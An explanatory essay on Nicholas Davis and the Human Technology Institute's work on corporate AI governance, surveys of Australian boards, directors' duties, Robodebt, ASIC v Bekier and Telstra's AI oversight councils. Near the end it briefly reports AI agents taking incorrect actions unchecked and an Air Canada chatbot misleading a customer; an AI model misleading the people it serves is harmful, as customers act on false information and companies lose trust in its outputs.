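# Nicholas Davis on corporate AI governance and Australian AI regulation

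## Who Nicholas Davis is and what his institute does

Nicholas Davis is Industry Professor of Emerging Technology at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), where he directs the Human Technology Institute (HTI) with Edward Santow and Sally Cripps. He works mainly on corporate governance, meaning the rules, relationships and processes by which people exercise and control authority in a company. He focuses in particular on how companies should govern their use of artificial intelligence (AI). He also takes part in the Australian debate over whether AI needs its own laws.

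Davis comes from Sydney and used to be a commercial lawyer, according to XPRIZE's short biography, *Nicholas Davis*. He later worked for the World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation behind the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, first as Head of Europe and then, from 2015 to 2019, as Head of Society and Innovation. In the second role he developed the Forum's theme of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" and wrote a book about it with the Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab. The book was called *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), though HTI now gives the title as *Shaping the Future of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*. After the Forum he was managing partner of SWIFT Partners, a Geneva consultancy, and he sits on the Consultative Panel of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the regulator that enforces directors' duties, according to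 Responsible Investment Association Australasia's *Professor Nicholas Davis*.

Schwab called the present wave of technological change the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Davis (2015), in *5 ways of understanding the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, defined it as a shift in how people produce, consume and relate to one another, caused by the convergence of the physical world, the digital world and human beings. Philbeck and Davis (2019), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, wrote that technological change transforms all industries and all parts of society. Davis's later work has a similar premise, that AI is a matter for every board, not just those of technology companies. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, told the Australian Government that AI had driven the Fourth Industrial Revolution for a decade while Australia was slow to adopt a strategy for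 regulating it.

HTI describes its purpose as building human values into new technologies. Its lawyers, policy specialists and data scientists advise governments, companies and civil society, train people, and draft proposals for law reform. One early proposal was a model law for facial recognition, which Davis, Lauren Perry and Santow published in September 2022. It would prohibit high-risk uses, with some exceptions, and allow lower-risk ones, such as people unlocking an online account with their face.

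### The AI Corporate Governance Program and its partners

Much of the work Davis has signed since then belongs to HTI's AI Corporate Governance Program (AICGP), which began in the same month. In a June 2023 webinar, whose transcript the Human Technology Institute (2023) published, he explained why the program focuses on companies. By his estimate, the private sector does about 90% of all major AI research and runs more than 95% of the AI applications people encounter in daily life, so HTI wanted to see how authority works inside private organisations. He gave these round numbers in a spoken answer, but his argument holds if they are roughly right.

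The programme mixed research with persuasion from the start. *Awareness to Action*, a 2025 account of the work by the Human Technology Institute (HTI), says the programme's original aims included greater awareness of AI risk among company leaders and a "significant increase in the desire for, and commitment to, concrete action". HTI surveyed and interviewed directors and executives, published a report on the results in May 2023, and then moved on to workshops, case studies and guides in a phase it labelled "Advocacy". HTI seems to have expected to find a governance gap before it measured one. The gap may be real, but the expectation is a reason to look hard at how HTI designed its survey.

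HTI's own figures for the programme's success mostly measure reach. It counts more than 1,000 directors, executives and other professionals whom it engaged directly, and more than 8,000 downloads in one week of the guidance it wrote with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), the directors' membership body. HTI claims less about whether companies changed what they do, and writes that many firms are still at an early stage. It also concluded that directors respond better to AI governance as a source of value than as a compliance burden, and recommends presenting it that way. The guides are meant to persuade busy people as well as give them practical help.

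The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic body, funds the programme. In August 2025 the Human Technology Institute (2025) announced that Minderoo had renewed its support to 2027, with further money for a separate programme on law and regulators. The software company Atlassian, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin joined at the outset as advisory partners. HTI thanks them for expertise, legal advice, advisory support and engagement with company directors. KPMG's Board Leadership Centre also partnered with HTI on a series of workshops that contributed to the early research. HTI's current page for the programme, the Human Technology Institute's *AI Corporate Governance Program*, lists Atlassian and Gilbert + Tobin as partners but no longer lists KPMG.

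These firms all have a stake in AI governance. Atlassian sells software with AI features. KPMG and Gilbert + Tobin sell advice, so any new obligation a board discovers could bring them work. Partners also appear as examples of good practice. HTI made KPMG one of its three "Lighthouse" case studies in 2024, and the 2026 directors' guide includes a case study of Atlassian's technology review. HTI has a stake too, because it offers organisations tailored advice and custom training in the skills it finds lacking.

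These interests do not all align. A software vendor gains little from customers who ask harder questions, yet Davis (2024) wrote that companies selling AI benefit, at least in the short term, from restricting information so that they can do deals with naive buyers. That claim is awkward for an institute with a software company among its partners, so it counts somewhat in favour of his independence. Readers still have reason to want outside evidence before accepting that a partner's practice is exemplary, or that companies need more expert help than they now buy.

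### Boards, managers and laws that name no technology

Shareholders own a company but do not usually run it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy, decides how much risk the company should accept and checks the results. Managers run the company, choosing suppliers, hiring staff and putting software to use. In large companies most directors are non-executive, meaning they hold no management job there. They meet at intervals and depend heavily on the information managers give them.

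That dependence is the practical difficulty with AI. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), from the AICD and the Human Technology Institute, asks boards to satisfy themselves that proper controls are in place. It says directors need a "minimum viable understanding" of AI so that they can put the right questions to management, but they need not become experts. But AI often enters a company inside software bought for another purpose, or through employees who use AI tools without approval (shadow AI). In either case managers may not know about it, and then a board that relies on their reports will not know either.

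HTI often uses the term "corporate leaders" for both non-executive directors and senior executives. The term is convenient, but it groups directors with the executives they oversee. A claim that corporate leaders lack certain knowledge could mean that managers never had it, or that managers had it and the board did not, and the two problems need different remedies.

Australian law is generally technology-neutral, so boards and managers have to work out their legal position from laws that mostly don't mention AI. Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024) write in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* that most laws "set requirements that apply to all technologies and none". These laws specify what a person or organisation must do or avoid, whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a machine-learning model does the work. The government confirmed in December 2025 that it would rely on such laws and would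 not introduce a standalone AI statute.

Davis and colleagues also treat technology-neutral law as the default, and they proposed a sequence of steps for reform. The government should first identify how existing laws apply to AI, then fill any gaps, generally with more neutral law. Where a good law exists but nobody applies it properly, the government should raise the problem with the relevant regulators and courts. Parliament should legislate for a particular technology only where neutral law is inadequate or otherwise inappropriate. Davis and colleagues give nuclear technology as an obvious exception and facial recognition as the one closest to AI.

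The advantage of this approach is that some law already applies to a new invention when it arrives, but somebody has to work out how. The legal scholars Bello y Villarino and Fraser complain that the government seems to expect courts, agencies, businesses and individuals to do this on their own.

Davis often returns to Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare payments, which shows both the strength and the weakness of relying on existing law. From 2015 the government compared the fortnightly earnings that welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. It spread the annual figure evenly over the year, treated the mismatch as an overpayment and demanded the money back. People with irregular work were especially at risk of false debts, because their earnings in a given fortnight could be far from the average. Entitlement under welfare law depended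 on what people earned each fortnight, so averaging could not prove a debt, as the government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019. The scheme was unlawful without any law about automation, but existing law took some four years to stop it, and by then the government had pursued several hundred thousand people.

A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Davis and colleagues concluded from its report that neither faulty technology nor the public servants in charge could alone explain the failure, and that many of the problems arose in the interaction between the two. They call systems like this, in which people and machines together produce the outcome, "sociotechnical". They therefore argue that regulation should generally place checks and balances on the individuals and organisations responsible for a system's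 outputs, instead of targeting the technology. The Human Technology Institute (2025) describes the affair as the impetus for the government's consultation on automated decisions by public bodies.

Robodebt may not prove much about companies, because it was run by a government, which has no shareholders or company directors, and its method was arithmetic. Sophie Farthing, who heads HTI's Policy Lab, said in the June 2023 webinar that the case was less about machine learning than about oversight. It is a strong example of failed oversight, because it shows that senior people can leave an automated process running while it harms others and breaks existing law. But one case doesn't show how often this happens in business, so it isn't evidence for the number in Davis's forecast of "thousands of Robodebt-esque crises across both industry and government".

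### Who wrote what, and what Davis holds

Not all of HTI's publications are Davis's work, though they share a vocabulary and often share authors. Lauren Solomon and Davis wrote the May 2023 survey report, *The State of AI Governance in Australia*. Solomon ran the AICGP from August 2022 to April 2024, and Davis called her the lead author in the webinar after the launch. He also credited her with one of the report's main ideas, the distinction between a harm, which falls on a person and is often irreversible, and a risk, which an organisation can put a price on.

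The guidance for boards is joint work too. Carney and Davis (2024) wrote a short paper on the people, skills and culture that AI governance requires, and HTI names Gaby Carney as its lead author. Davis and Mark Rigotti, the AICD's chief executive, signed the foreword to the first version of *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (AICD and Human Technology Institute, 2024). HTI credits Llewellyn Spink, who now leads the AICGP, with leading the development of that guide. Carney, Spink and Davis from HTI and Simon Mitchell from the AICD co-wrote the June 2026 version.

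Davis signed HTI's August 2023 submission to the government, with Farthing and Santow. He did not sign its October 2024 submission on mandatory guardrails, the binding requirements the government was then proposing for high-risk AI. Farthing, Perry, Sarah Sacher and Santow wrote that submission, so its detailed legal proposals are theirs, and Davis may not agree with all of them. Santow, not Davis, sat on the AI Expert Group that advised the government on high-risk AI.

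Davis gives his own view of the guardrails in a September 2024 article published under his name alone. He welcomes the government's proposals and urges businesses to adopt the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, the non-binding version of the guardrails, without waiting for legislation. HTI says it took part in developing that standard, so Davis is recommending a project his own institute was involved in.

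Davis argues that Australian company directors already have legal duties over the AI their companies use, above all the duty of care and diligence in section 180 of the Corporations Act. He thinks most companies lack the knowledge, strategy and procedures their directors need to meet those duties. He also argues that clearer rules and common standards would fix a market where buyers cannot judge what they are buying.

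## What HTI's surveys found about how companies govern AI

HTI's evidence that companies govern AI poorly comes mainly from the study behind Solomon and Davis's May 2023 report. Between December 2022 and April 2023, HTI surveyed 268 company directors and executives, held workshops with 50 directors and conducted 30 interviews. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was just reaching ordinary offices, and few companies had had time to write rules for it.

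### The 2023 results

In the survey, 64% of respondents said their organisation used AI or planned to. Only 10% had an AI strategy, and 13 to 14% had principles for AI or data ethics. Among organisations that used AI, 46% claimed to have done a risk assessment. If the strategy figure covers everyone who answered, it represents about 27 people. Its sampling error is about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain why so few had one.

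In their text, Solomon and Davis round the 64% up to "two-thirds" or more. UTS (2023) wrote in its press release that around two-thirds of Australian organisations were using AI or actively planning to. The rounding does little harm, but generalising from 268 survey respondents to Australian organisations is a bigger step, because most Australian businesses are very small and small businesses use AI much less. The AICD and Human Technology Institute cite 2025 figures from the National AI Centre, a government body that supports AI adoption, which put adoption at 82% among businesses with 200 to 500 employees and 33% among micro-businesses.

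A company without an AI strategy may not have a governance problem. In the 2026 directors' guide, the AICD and HTI present Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, as an example of good governance, and Telstra includes AI in its corporate strategy rather than having a separate AI strategy. The guide also accepts that a small organisation may not need a dedicated AI committee or formal documents. Some of the 90% without an AI strategy in 2023 may have been in a similar position, but probably not most, since few had ethics principles either.

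Among those HTI surveyed, 35% of directors but only 12% of executives said AI was on their company's risk register, the list of its main risks and the people responsible for them. Executives work more closely with the register, so they probably know better what is on it. If they were right, many directors wrongly believed that their company was tracking AI risk, and directors who think management is handling a risk have less reason to ask about it. But the two groups may have come from different companies, in which case both could have answered correctly. HTI could check this by asking a director and an executive in each company the same question.

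HTI's workshops and interviews produced a starker result: four of the 80 people questioned (5%) had a structured system for governing AI. With a group this small, the true rate among similar people could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. Directors who attend a workshop on AI are probably more interested in it than most, so the rate among all directors may be lower. On the other hand, HTI decided what counted as "structured", and it had its own view of good governance.

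### Why Solomon and Davis thought the figures too favourable

Solomon and Davis thought even these low figures overstated how well companies governed AI, partly because of shadow AI and AI hidden in bought products. A company can assess every AI system it knows about and still miss one that its payroll supplier switched on in an update. Its respondents will then report less AI than the company uses and overstate how much of it is under control. The 46% who said they had done a risk assessment may have assessed only some of their AI systems.

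Solomon and Davis also found companies that relied on a single in-house "guru". Such a company can truthfully say in a survey that it has AI expertise, but nobody else there can check the guru's work, and the company loses that expertise if the guru resigns. Other companies kept their AI risks in spreadsheets. If a spreadsheet is outside the company's main risk system, the board may never see the risks listed in it.

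These explanations are plausible, and the Human Technology Institute strengthened them in its 2025 account of the programme, where it wrote that most of the 268 respondents were unaware of where and how their organisations used AI. This strongly supports the claim that governance was weak. It also makes the survey less reliable as a measure of anything else, because people who don't know where their company uses AI can't say with much confidence whether it does. The survey probably understated the true rate of AI use, but its results don't show by how much.

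### The "experience effect"

Solomon and Davis reported an "experience effect", in which heavy users of AI rated its risk either very high or very low. This seems plausible, since users who have watched an AI system fail in front of customers may become alarmed, and those who have only seen it sort invoices may decide that the concern is exaggerated.

However, only 8% of respondents used AI in multiple ways. That is about 21 people if the 8% is a share of the whole sample, or about 14 if it is a share of those who used AI or planned to. If half of a group of 21 rated the risk very high, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points in either direction.

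With so few answers, the split can suggest a hypothesis but can't establish one. A larger sample would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but it still wouldn't show that experience caused the split. Organisations with many uses of AI also differ from others in size and industry, and a hospital has good reason to rate the risk higher than a clothing retailer does. People who already thought AI was safe may also have adopted it sooner, in which case their low ratings would reflect what they believed before they used it.

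### What had changed by late 2025

In late 2025, HTI ran another survey of 419 directors, senior executives and decision-makers. The AICD and HTI quote some of the results in their June 2026 guide, where they describe the survey as "forthcoming". HTI does not seem to have published the full report since.

In the 2025 survey, 90% of organisations were using AI or planning to, up from 64% in the earlier one. Sampling error would account for only about six points of that rise, but a change in who answered could account for more. The 2025 group includes "decision-makers" as well as directors and executives, and the mix of company sizes may have changed too. On the National AI Centre's figures, a sample made up entirely of businesses with 200 to 500 employees would have an adoption rate of 82%, while one split evenly between such businesses and micro-businesses would have a rate of about 58%.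 That 24-point gap is almost as large as the 26-point rise between HTI's surveys.

AI use almost certainly rose over those three years, since generative AI spread into standard office software, but the 26-point difference is a poor measure of how fast. Both figures also count companies that only plan to use AI, so some of the increase could come from plans rather than use.

The 2025 survey also covered agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with some independence. Of the organisations surveyed, 32.5% reported at least one agentic use and another 12.9% planned one. IT and security was the most common area, at 35.6%, followed by marketing and sales at 34.5% and back-office work at 31.6%. The first two shares exceed the 32.5% of organisations with any agentic use, so HTI presumably calculated them from a smaller group. The guide also cites a 2026 Deloitte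 report, in which 23% of businesses used agentic AI to at least a moderate extent. The two results are compatible because HTI's figure includes organisations with only a single trial.

HTI then asked which roles were primarily responsible for making sure AI systems operate safely, lawfully and responsibly. Respondents most often named the chief executive (52.9%), ahead of technology or data chiefs (46.1%), legal or compliance executives (31.8%) and risk executives (23.4%). Only 21.8% named the board. Smaller organisations were more likely to name the chief executive, and those with more than 200 staff usually named a technology executive.

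The overlap between the answers is more of a concern than the figure for the board. The question was about running AI systems safely, which is management's job, so a well-informed respondent could reasonably leave the board out. But the shares add up to 176%, so respondents named nearly two "primarily responsible" roles on average. Some companies may divide the work sensibly between, say, a technology chief and a lawyer, while in others each may assume that the other is dealing with it. The guide describes blurred responsibility as a frequent problem, but the survey result doesn't show which companies have it.

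Cyber security was the AI risk that most concerned respondents when it came to board oversight. The guide gives no new figures for AI strategies, ethics principles, risk assessments or risk registers, the measures on which companies did badly in 2023. HTI has therefore published evidence that AI use grew, but not on whether governance kept up. Davis said in August 2025 that governance was maturing but that many organisations were still at the start, according to UTS (2025). He is well placed to judge because he had spent three years talking to directors, but he spoke before the new survey took place, so he wasn't summarising its results.

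### What other Australian surveys found

Davis and HTI both cite another survey, the Responsible AI Index, in which 78% of organisations believed they used AI responsibly but only 29% had put responsible practices in place. The market research firm Fifth Quadrant produces the index, and the National AI Centre sponsored it. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Full Report* (2024) is based on a survey of 413 people who made decisions about AI strategy, such as chief information officers and heads of data. All worked in organisations with at least 20 employees that had deployed AI or were deploying it.

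This sample is better than HTI's for judging how companies treat AI they already have, because it leaves out those with no AI to govern. Its respondents should also know more than the average director about the technology and what their organisation does with it, which makes the gap between 78% and 29% more informative. But both numbers are self-reported, and the size of the gap depends on which practices Fifth Quadrant asked about and how many it required for an organisation to count.

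The fieldwork took place in March and April 2024, before the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September, so the 29% cannot show how companies responded to the standard. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Full report* (2025) is more useful for that, because Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 people in April and May 2025 and changed some questions to match the standard more closely. Fifth Quadrant also kept part of the index comparable from year to year, which HTI has not yet done publicly for its own governance measures.

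Training was the weak point in Governance Institute of Australia's *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report* (2025), which drew on 344 respondents across a range of roles and organisation sizes. The institute reported in its announcement, *Call for business to bridge the growing AI divide*, that 46% had done no AI training and only 10% had advanced or formal qualifications. This supports Davis's view that companies lack the knowledge they need, although a company doesn't need every manager to hold a qualification. The institute also reported that 88% had trouble connecting generative AI to older systems, which is more a problem for IT departments than for boards. The National AI Centre sponsored this survey too, alongside Diligent, which sells software to boards, and the accounting network PKF. The survey is independent of HTI, but its backers also have an interest in companies taking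 governance more seriously.

ChannelLife Australia reported research, apparently by the business software company SAP, in which 49% of Australian organisations said that AI agents had already taken incorrect actions during pilots or deployment, usually causing rework and delay. In 43% of organisations, no person checked or approved the agents' work, and only 41% offered training on AI use and risk. SAP sells AI products, so it has little to gain from exaggerating how often agents go wrong. If similar rates held among the third of organisations that reported agentic AI to HTI, many boards were already responsible for agents that had made mistakes and whose work no person checked.

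Even so, a survey of 975 senior decision-makers in 13 markets by the law firm DLA Piper put overall confidence in AI at 75% in Australia and New Zealand (Tarre, 2026, *ANZ firms stay upbeat on AI despite governance fears*). The survey also found gaps in supplier oversight, contractual protections and internal governance. An even split would give only 75 respondents per market, so the local percentage is rough. In the Responsible AI Index, companies also rated their use of AI more highly than their practices justified.

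The surveys point in the same direction but differ on the size of the problem. Their percentages can't be compared directly because they used different definitions of governance and different groups of respondents. All of them rely on what respondents say about their own organisations, so an audit of a random sample of companies that checked their risk registers and the software in use would be more useful than another survey.

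### The workers nobody asked

HTI also studied how Australian workers experience AI and automation. It published *Invisible Bystanders*, a qualitative study with the research firm Essential Media, in May 2024. The title refers to the finding that workers were bystanders while others developed and introduced the systems they had to work with. The 2026 guide describes worker engagement more mildly, as often limited.

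A qualitative study can show what leaders miss when they leave their staff out, though not what share of employers do so. This complements the 2023 survey, in which most leaders did not know where their organisations used AI. Employees know which unapproved tools they use, and they are often the first to see an approved one go wrong, so asking them is an easy way for a company to find out. In June 2025 HTI followed the study with a guide to involving workers at every stage of an AI project.

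## Directors' duties over AI and how a board can meet them

Davis and his colleagues at HTI argue that weak AI governance is a legal problem for directors as well as a management problem. They base this on two sections of the Corporations Act, neither of which mentions AI.

Section 180(1) requires directors and other officers to act with the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in the same office, with the same responsibilities, in a company in the same circumstances. Section 181 requires them to act in good faith in the company's best interests and for a proper purpose. A company's use of AI is part of its circumstances under section 180(1). A reasonable director of a bank that approves loans with a machine-learning model would want to know more about AI than a director of a bakery whose bookkeeper sometimes asks a chatbot for help. The more a company relies on AI, and the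 more damage a failure could do, the more oversight the duty requires. Section 181 is less relevant because a director who neglects AI is usually careless rather than dishonest.

ASIC endorsed this reading in October 2024, when it wrote that directors' duties "extend to the adoption, deployment and use of AI" in a report that the AICD and Human Technology Institute quote in their 2026 guide. ASIC added that directors should be aware of how their companies use AI, how far they themselves rely on AI-generated information, and the reasonably foreseeable risks. In 2026 Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, told a law school audience that directors must educate themselves about the AI they use and the AI in their company's operations, according to Lawyers Weekly's *AI regulation lag no excuse for directors, Chief Justice says*. The report and the lecture don't bind courts, but a director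 would now struggle to argue that AI falls outside the duty.

Directors owe this duty to their company, not to its customers or job applicants. A director can still become liable when the company mistreats such people, through what lawyers call stepping-stone liability. The company breaks a law and, as a result, faces fines, legal fees or the loss of customers. A director who could have foreseen the breach and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it was careless with the company's interests. The law firm Holding Redlich, in *Federal Court decision pierces the corporate veil for breach of director duties*, cites a 2024 case about Holista Colltech as a sign that ASIC will use directors' personal liability as a deterrent.

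But the second step is not automatic. In *Cassimatis v ASIC* (2020), the Full Federal Court upheld a finding against two directors of Storm Financial, an advice firm that had steered vulnerable clients into heavily leveraged investments. The court examined the directors' own conduct and did not treat the company's breach as enough to make them liable.

### A recruitment tool that discriminates

Suppose a retailer licenses software that ranks job applicants. The supplier trained it on records of past hires, most of them men, and it gives women lower scores. The retailer may be liable under the Sex Discrimination Act even if nobody there meant to disadvantage women, because the Act also covers indirect discrimination. Blaming the supplier is no defence, though the retailer's contract may let it recover some of the cost. Privacy law may apply too, since the software uses applicants' personal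 information. From 10 December 2026, companies covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies when they use personal information in certain automated decisions that could significantly affect people.

A rejected applicant would bring the discrimination claim against the retailer. ASIC or the retailer itself would normally bring a section 180 case against a director, and would need different evidence. ASIC would have to prove that a reasonable person in the director's position would have foreseen the risk to the company and taken steps to address it that the director did not. HopgoodGanim's *High stakes governance* adds that courts judge directors on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a test that exposed the bias a year later wouldn't help ASIC much.

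The result therefore depends on who knew what. If the human resources team switched on the ranking feature in an update and told nobody, a non-executive director probably hasn't breached the duty just by not knowing. But a director who never asked where the company used AI is in a weaker position than before ASIC's statement. If the head of human resources saw the skewed scores and kept quiet, she may be liable herself, provided she is senior enough to count as an officer. ASIC's case against the board would be strongest if the scores were in the board papers and the directors approved the software without asking about them.

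Directors also have some protection under the business judgment rule in section 180(2). A director who makes a business judgment meets the duty of care if they act in good faith for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest in the matter, inform themselves as far as they reasonably believe appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. The rule could protect a board that asked for bias tests, discussed the results and bought software that later went wrong, but not a board that never considered the software, because that board made no decision. New Zealand's Supreme Court similarly requires directors to have consciously considered the matter to rely on the rule there, according to Bell Gully's *Directors' duties*.

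The business judgment rule weakens the more alarming version of HTI's argument, that any serious AI failure puts directors at risk. It also gives boards another reason to follow HTI's practical advice, because a record of the questions they asked and the answers they received can help them defend their decisions.

### What *ASIC v Bekier* decided

The most relevant recent judgment concerns The Star Entertainment Group, a casino operator. In December 2022 ASIC sued eleven of its current and former directors and officers over their handling of money-laundering risks. The case concerned Star's dealings with junkets, which bring wealthy gamblers to casinos, and with its bank over UnionPay cards. In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that Matthias Bekier, the former chief executive, and Paula Martin, the former chief legal and risk officer, had breached section 180. According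 to Mallesons' *Oversight Annual digest of cases against directors commenced or concluded in 2025* (2026), they had failed to tell the board about serious compliance risks and failed to act on them.

*ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) reports that ASIC proved four of its seven allegations against Bekier and all three against Martin. Two other executives had already admitted breaches. The court later disqualified Bekier and Martin and ordered them to pay penalties, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). But ASIC lost its case against all seven non-executive directors.

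This result supports Davis's general claim about existing law, because Justice Lee applied an old duty to a failure of oversight without a new statute. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Information, oversight and modern duty of care* describes the content of the duty as settled. The result gives less support to warnings about non-executive directors' liability over AI, because the court held executives liable for keeping information from the board and cleared the non-executive directors. HTI's phrase "corporate leaders" obscures this difference in exposure.

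Non-executives can't take much comfort from it. LSJ, the journal of the New South Wales Law Society, reports that they escaped narrowly and that the judge sharply criticised them for insufficient scrutiny. Directors may rely on management only until obvious warning signs call for harder questions. They must also control the information that reaches them, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Governance accountability after ASIC v Bekier & Ors*, so a board can't just wait for management to mention AI.

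Justice Lee also discussed directors' own use of AI. AICD's *AI and board reporting* recounts his complaint that board papers had grown from a modest bundle into "an electronic publishing project". He accepted that directors might use AI to cope with them, but he worried about the "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer summaries without an agreed policy. A summary can help a director find the important pages, but the director still has to read them and question management. Telstra has since built an in-house agent to help its directors analyse board papers. Using such an agent under rules the board has agreed is probably safer than each director pasting confidential papers into a public chatbot.

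These remarks did not affect who won. ASIC had started the case less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and it concerned earlier conduct. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, call it the first Australian case to consider the use of AI in a board setting. No Australian court appears to have held a director liable for a company's use of AI. The nearest comparison may be ASIC's case against FIIG Securities. According to Tewari, in *First ASIC penalty for cybersecurity failures*, this was the first time ASIC had won a penalty for cyber security failures. The Federal Court ordered the company, not its directors, to pay it.

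### Turning the duty into a board procedure

The AICD and the Human Technology Institute sort AI harms by three sources, to help boards see what they have to prevent. An AI system can fail to work as intended, like the biased recruitment tool. People can use AI maliciously or to mislead, for instance in a scam. Or a company can use a working system recklessly, by scanning customers' faces without authority or automating so much that its staff lose critical skills. Their 2024 guide grouped malicious and reckless use together. Separating them is an improvement, because better software doesn't stop a company from using it recklessly. A system failure can also involve reckless use, if a company learns that its software is biased and keeps using it.

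*AI Governance Operating Model* (Carney and Davis, 2026) sets out HTI's procedure for managing all this. The model has four parts, and HTI recommends starting with strategy. The table lists the reporting that Carney and Davis suggest alongside warning signs from the 2026 guide.

| Part | What the board decides or checks | What management reports | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | How AI should serve the company's goals, how much risk to accept, what to fund first | Returns, planned investments, position against competitors | Many new tools with no link to strategy; no agreed risk appetite |
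| Structure | Who is accountable, who approves high-risk uses, what goes to the board | Committee activity, whether practice matches the rules | Unclear responsibility; AI risks reach the board late or not at all |
| Practices | Whether the company has an AI inventory, an AI policy, risk assessments and a plan to comply with the law | Main risks, state of controls, test results, new legal requirements | No process for assessing AI systems; agents in use without controls |
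| Enablers | Whether data, technology, training and consultation can support the plan | Staff training, workforce plans, stakeholder feedback, emissions | No data inventory; little training; no account of how AI affects people |

The inventory may be the most useful item, because a board can't oversee systems that nobody has listed. Carney and Davis say it can be a simple list of each system, its main uses, the business areas that use it and the person responsible.

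Most of the warning signs are missing documents or processes. A company could fix them all and still run the biased recruitment tool. Even the suggested reports include no explicit count of AI incidents or complaints, though a board could ask for one. For recruitment software, directors would learn more from the proportions of men and women who pass each stage than from a list of the committee's meetings.

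HTI's publications also differ on who should be in charge of AI governance. Carney and Davis want one senior executive to be accountable, while the AICD and HTI's guide, published a month later, allows large companies to share the job among several. Having one accountable executive seems better, because many respondents to HTI's 2025 survey named more than one "primarily responsible" role.

AI agents need tighter controls than chatbots because they can act on a mistake and keep acting on it overnight. The AICD and HTI recommend that companies define which tasks an agent may perform, limit what it can read or change, and log its actions for auditing. An agent that handles refunds might have permission to look up orders and pay small refunds, but not to change a customer's bank details. Their guide describes agents as IT systems rather than employees or contractors, so a company shouldn't expect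 to avoid responsibility for what they do. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for a website chatbot that had misled a customer, but a Canadian tribunal rejected its argument.

When a company buys an AI product from an outside vendor, the AICD and HTI want its board to understand how the company tested the product before adopting it, who owns the vendor, which other providers the vendor depends on and what happens if the system goes down. The company should keep checking the vendor's security and data handling, and its contract should cover performance, reporting, notice of incidents and a right to run tests. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a small retailer buying a standard subscription may have to accept the vendor's terms.

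### Why Telstra replaced its AI risk council

Telstra has applied this kind of procedure to many uses of AI. In 2024 its Risk Council for AI and Data examined uses of AI and reported monthly to a council of executives, according to Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2024). Significant risks went to the board's audit and risk committee, which briefed the full board twice a year. When the institute published the study, Davis said that no single approach suited every organisation, but that many would start where Telstra had, with a solid inventory of data and AI systems and a strategic view of where to use AI, according to its *HTI launches AI Governance Lighthouse Case Study Series* (2024).

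Two years later Telstra had replaced RCAID. The Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026) attributes the change to the council's overlap with other functions and to doubts that it could handle a growing number of cases quickly and consistently. The council also heard early ideas and nearly finished proposals in the same forum, so some discussions ended without a clear decision.

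Its successor, the AI Risk Oversight Council (AIROC), confirms that the privacy and cyber security teams have done their reviews but doesn't repeat them. It meets weekly instead of fortnightly, with informal discussions of early ideas and separate meetings to endorse finished projects. Telstra added members from its human resources and customer design teams, who would be well placed to spot problems in tools such as recruitment software.

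Telstra also changed how cases reach the council. Staff enter a proposed system on a single platform and answer yes-or-no questions in plain English. The system is then classed as high or low impact, and AIROC reviews every high-impact system. Telstra dropped the old "medium" category because it was ambiguous. This makes the process faster, but the first classification matters more, because AIROC won't see a system that a manager wrongly marks as low impact. The AI risk team checks low-impact entries each month, so it may catch the mistake, though possibly after people have started using the system.

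Two other changes look easy to copy. Telstra gave staff access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant only after they had finished training in responsible AI, which more than 18,000 did. It also gives every AI system a named owner, according to Telstra's *Building Trust in the Age of AI*. HTI presents Telstra as a model company but reports that it is still working out how to govern AI agents, the newest systems.

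### How HTI's advice changed

Telstra's experience fits a wider shift in what HTI tells boards. In 2023 Solomon and Davis called existing IT governance inadequate for AI. The 2024 guide repeated the point, describing IT risk frameworks as "largely unsuited" to it, and gave directors eight elements to work through:

- roles and responsibilities
- governance structures
- people, skills and culture
- principles, policies and strategy
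- practices, processes and controls
- supporting infrastructure
- stakeholder engagement and impact assessment
- monitoring, reporting and evaluation

Carney and Davis say that all eight elements fit within the newer operating model, so HTI mostly regrouped them. The main change is that strategy, which used to share an element with principles and policies, now comes first.

The advice on committees changed more. In the 2026 guide, the AICD and HTI tell boards that a dedicated AI body may not be necessary, and they expect many companies to manage AI through their existing risk frameworks. Canteen, a charity for young people affected by cancer, plans to adapt existing functions rather than create parallel ones, according to the Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026). Commonwealth Bank includes AI in its ordinary risk framework but also has a separate committee for higher-risk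 uses.

The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2024 guide already let boards choose between existing and new structures, and a company can reasonably keep its old risk framework if it updates it for AI. But the change gives directors reason to be wary of treating any edition as a legal standard. A court might use the guides as evidence of what a careful director knew at the time. It would be harder to argue that a board breached its duty by not setting up an AI committee in 2024, since the same publishers said two years later that a board might not need one.

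### Whether the model works

HTI doesn't seem to have published evidence that companies following its model have fewer AI failures or earn better returns. Its Telstra study has no figures for incidents, errors or profits before and after the new council. The 18,000 completions show that people will take a course to get a tool they want, but not that they made fewer mistakes afterwards. Atlassian's confidence that a shorter review form wouldn't lower the quality of its assessments is an opinion rather than a measurement.

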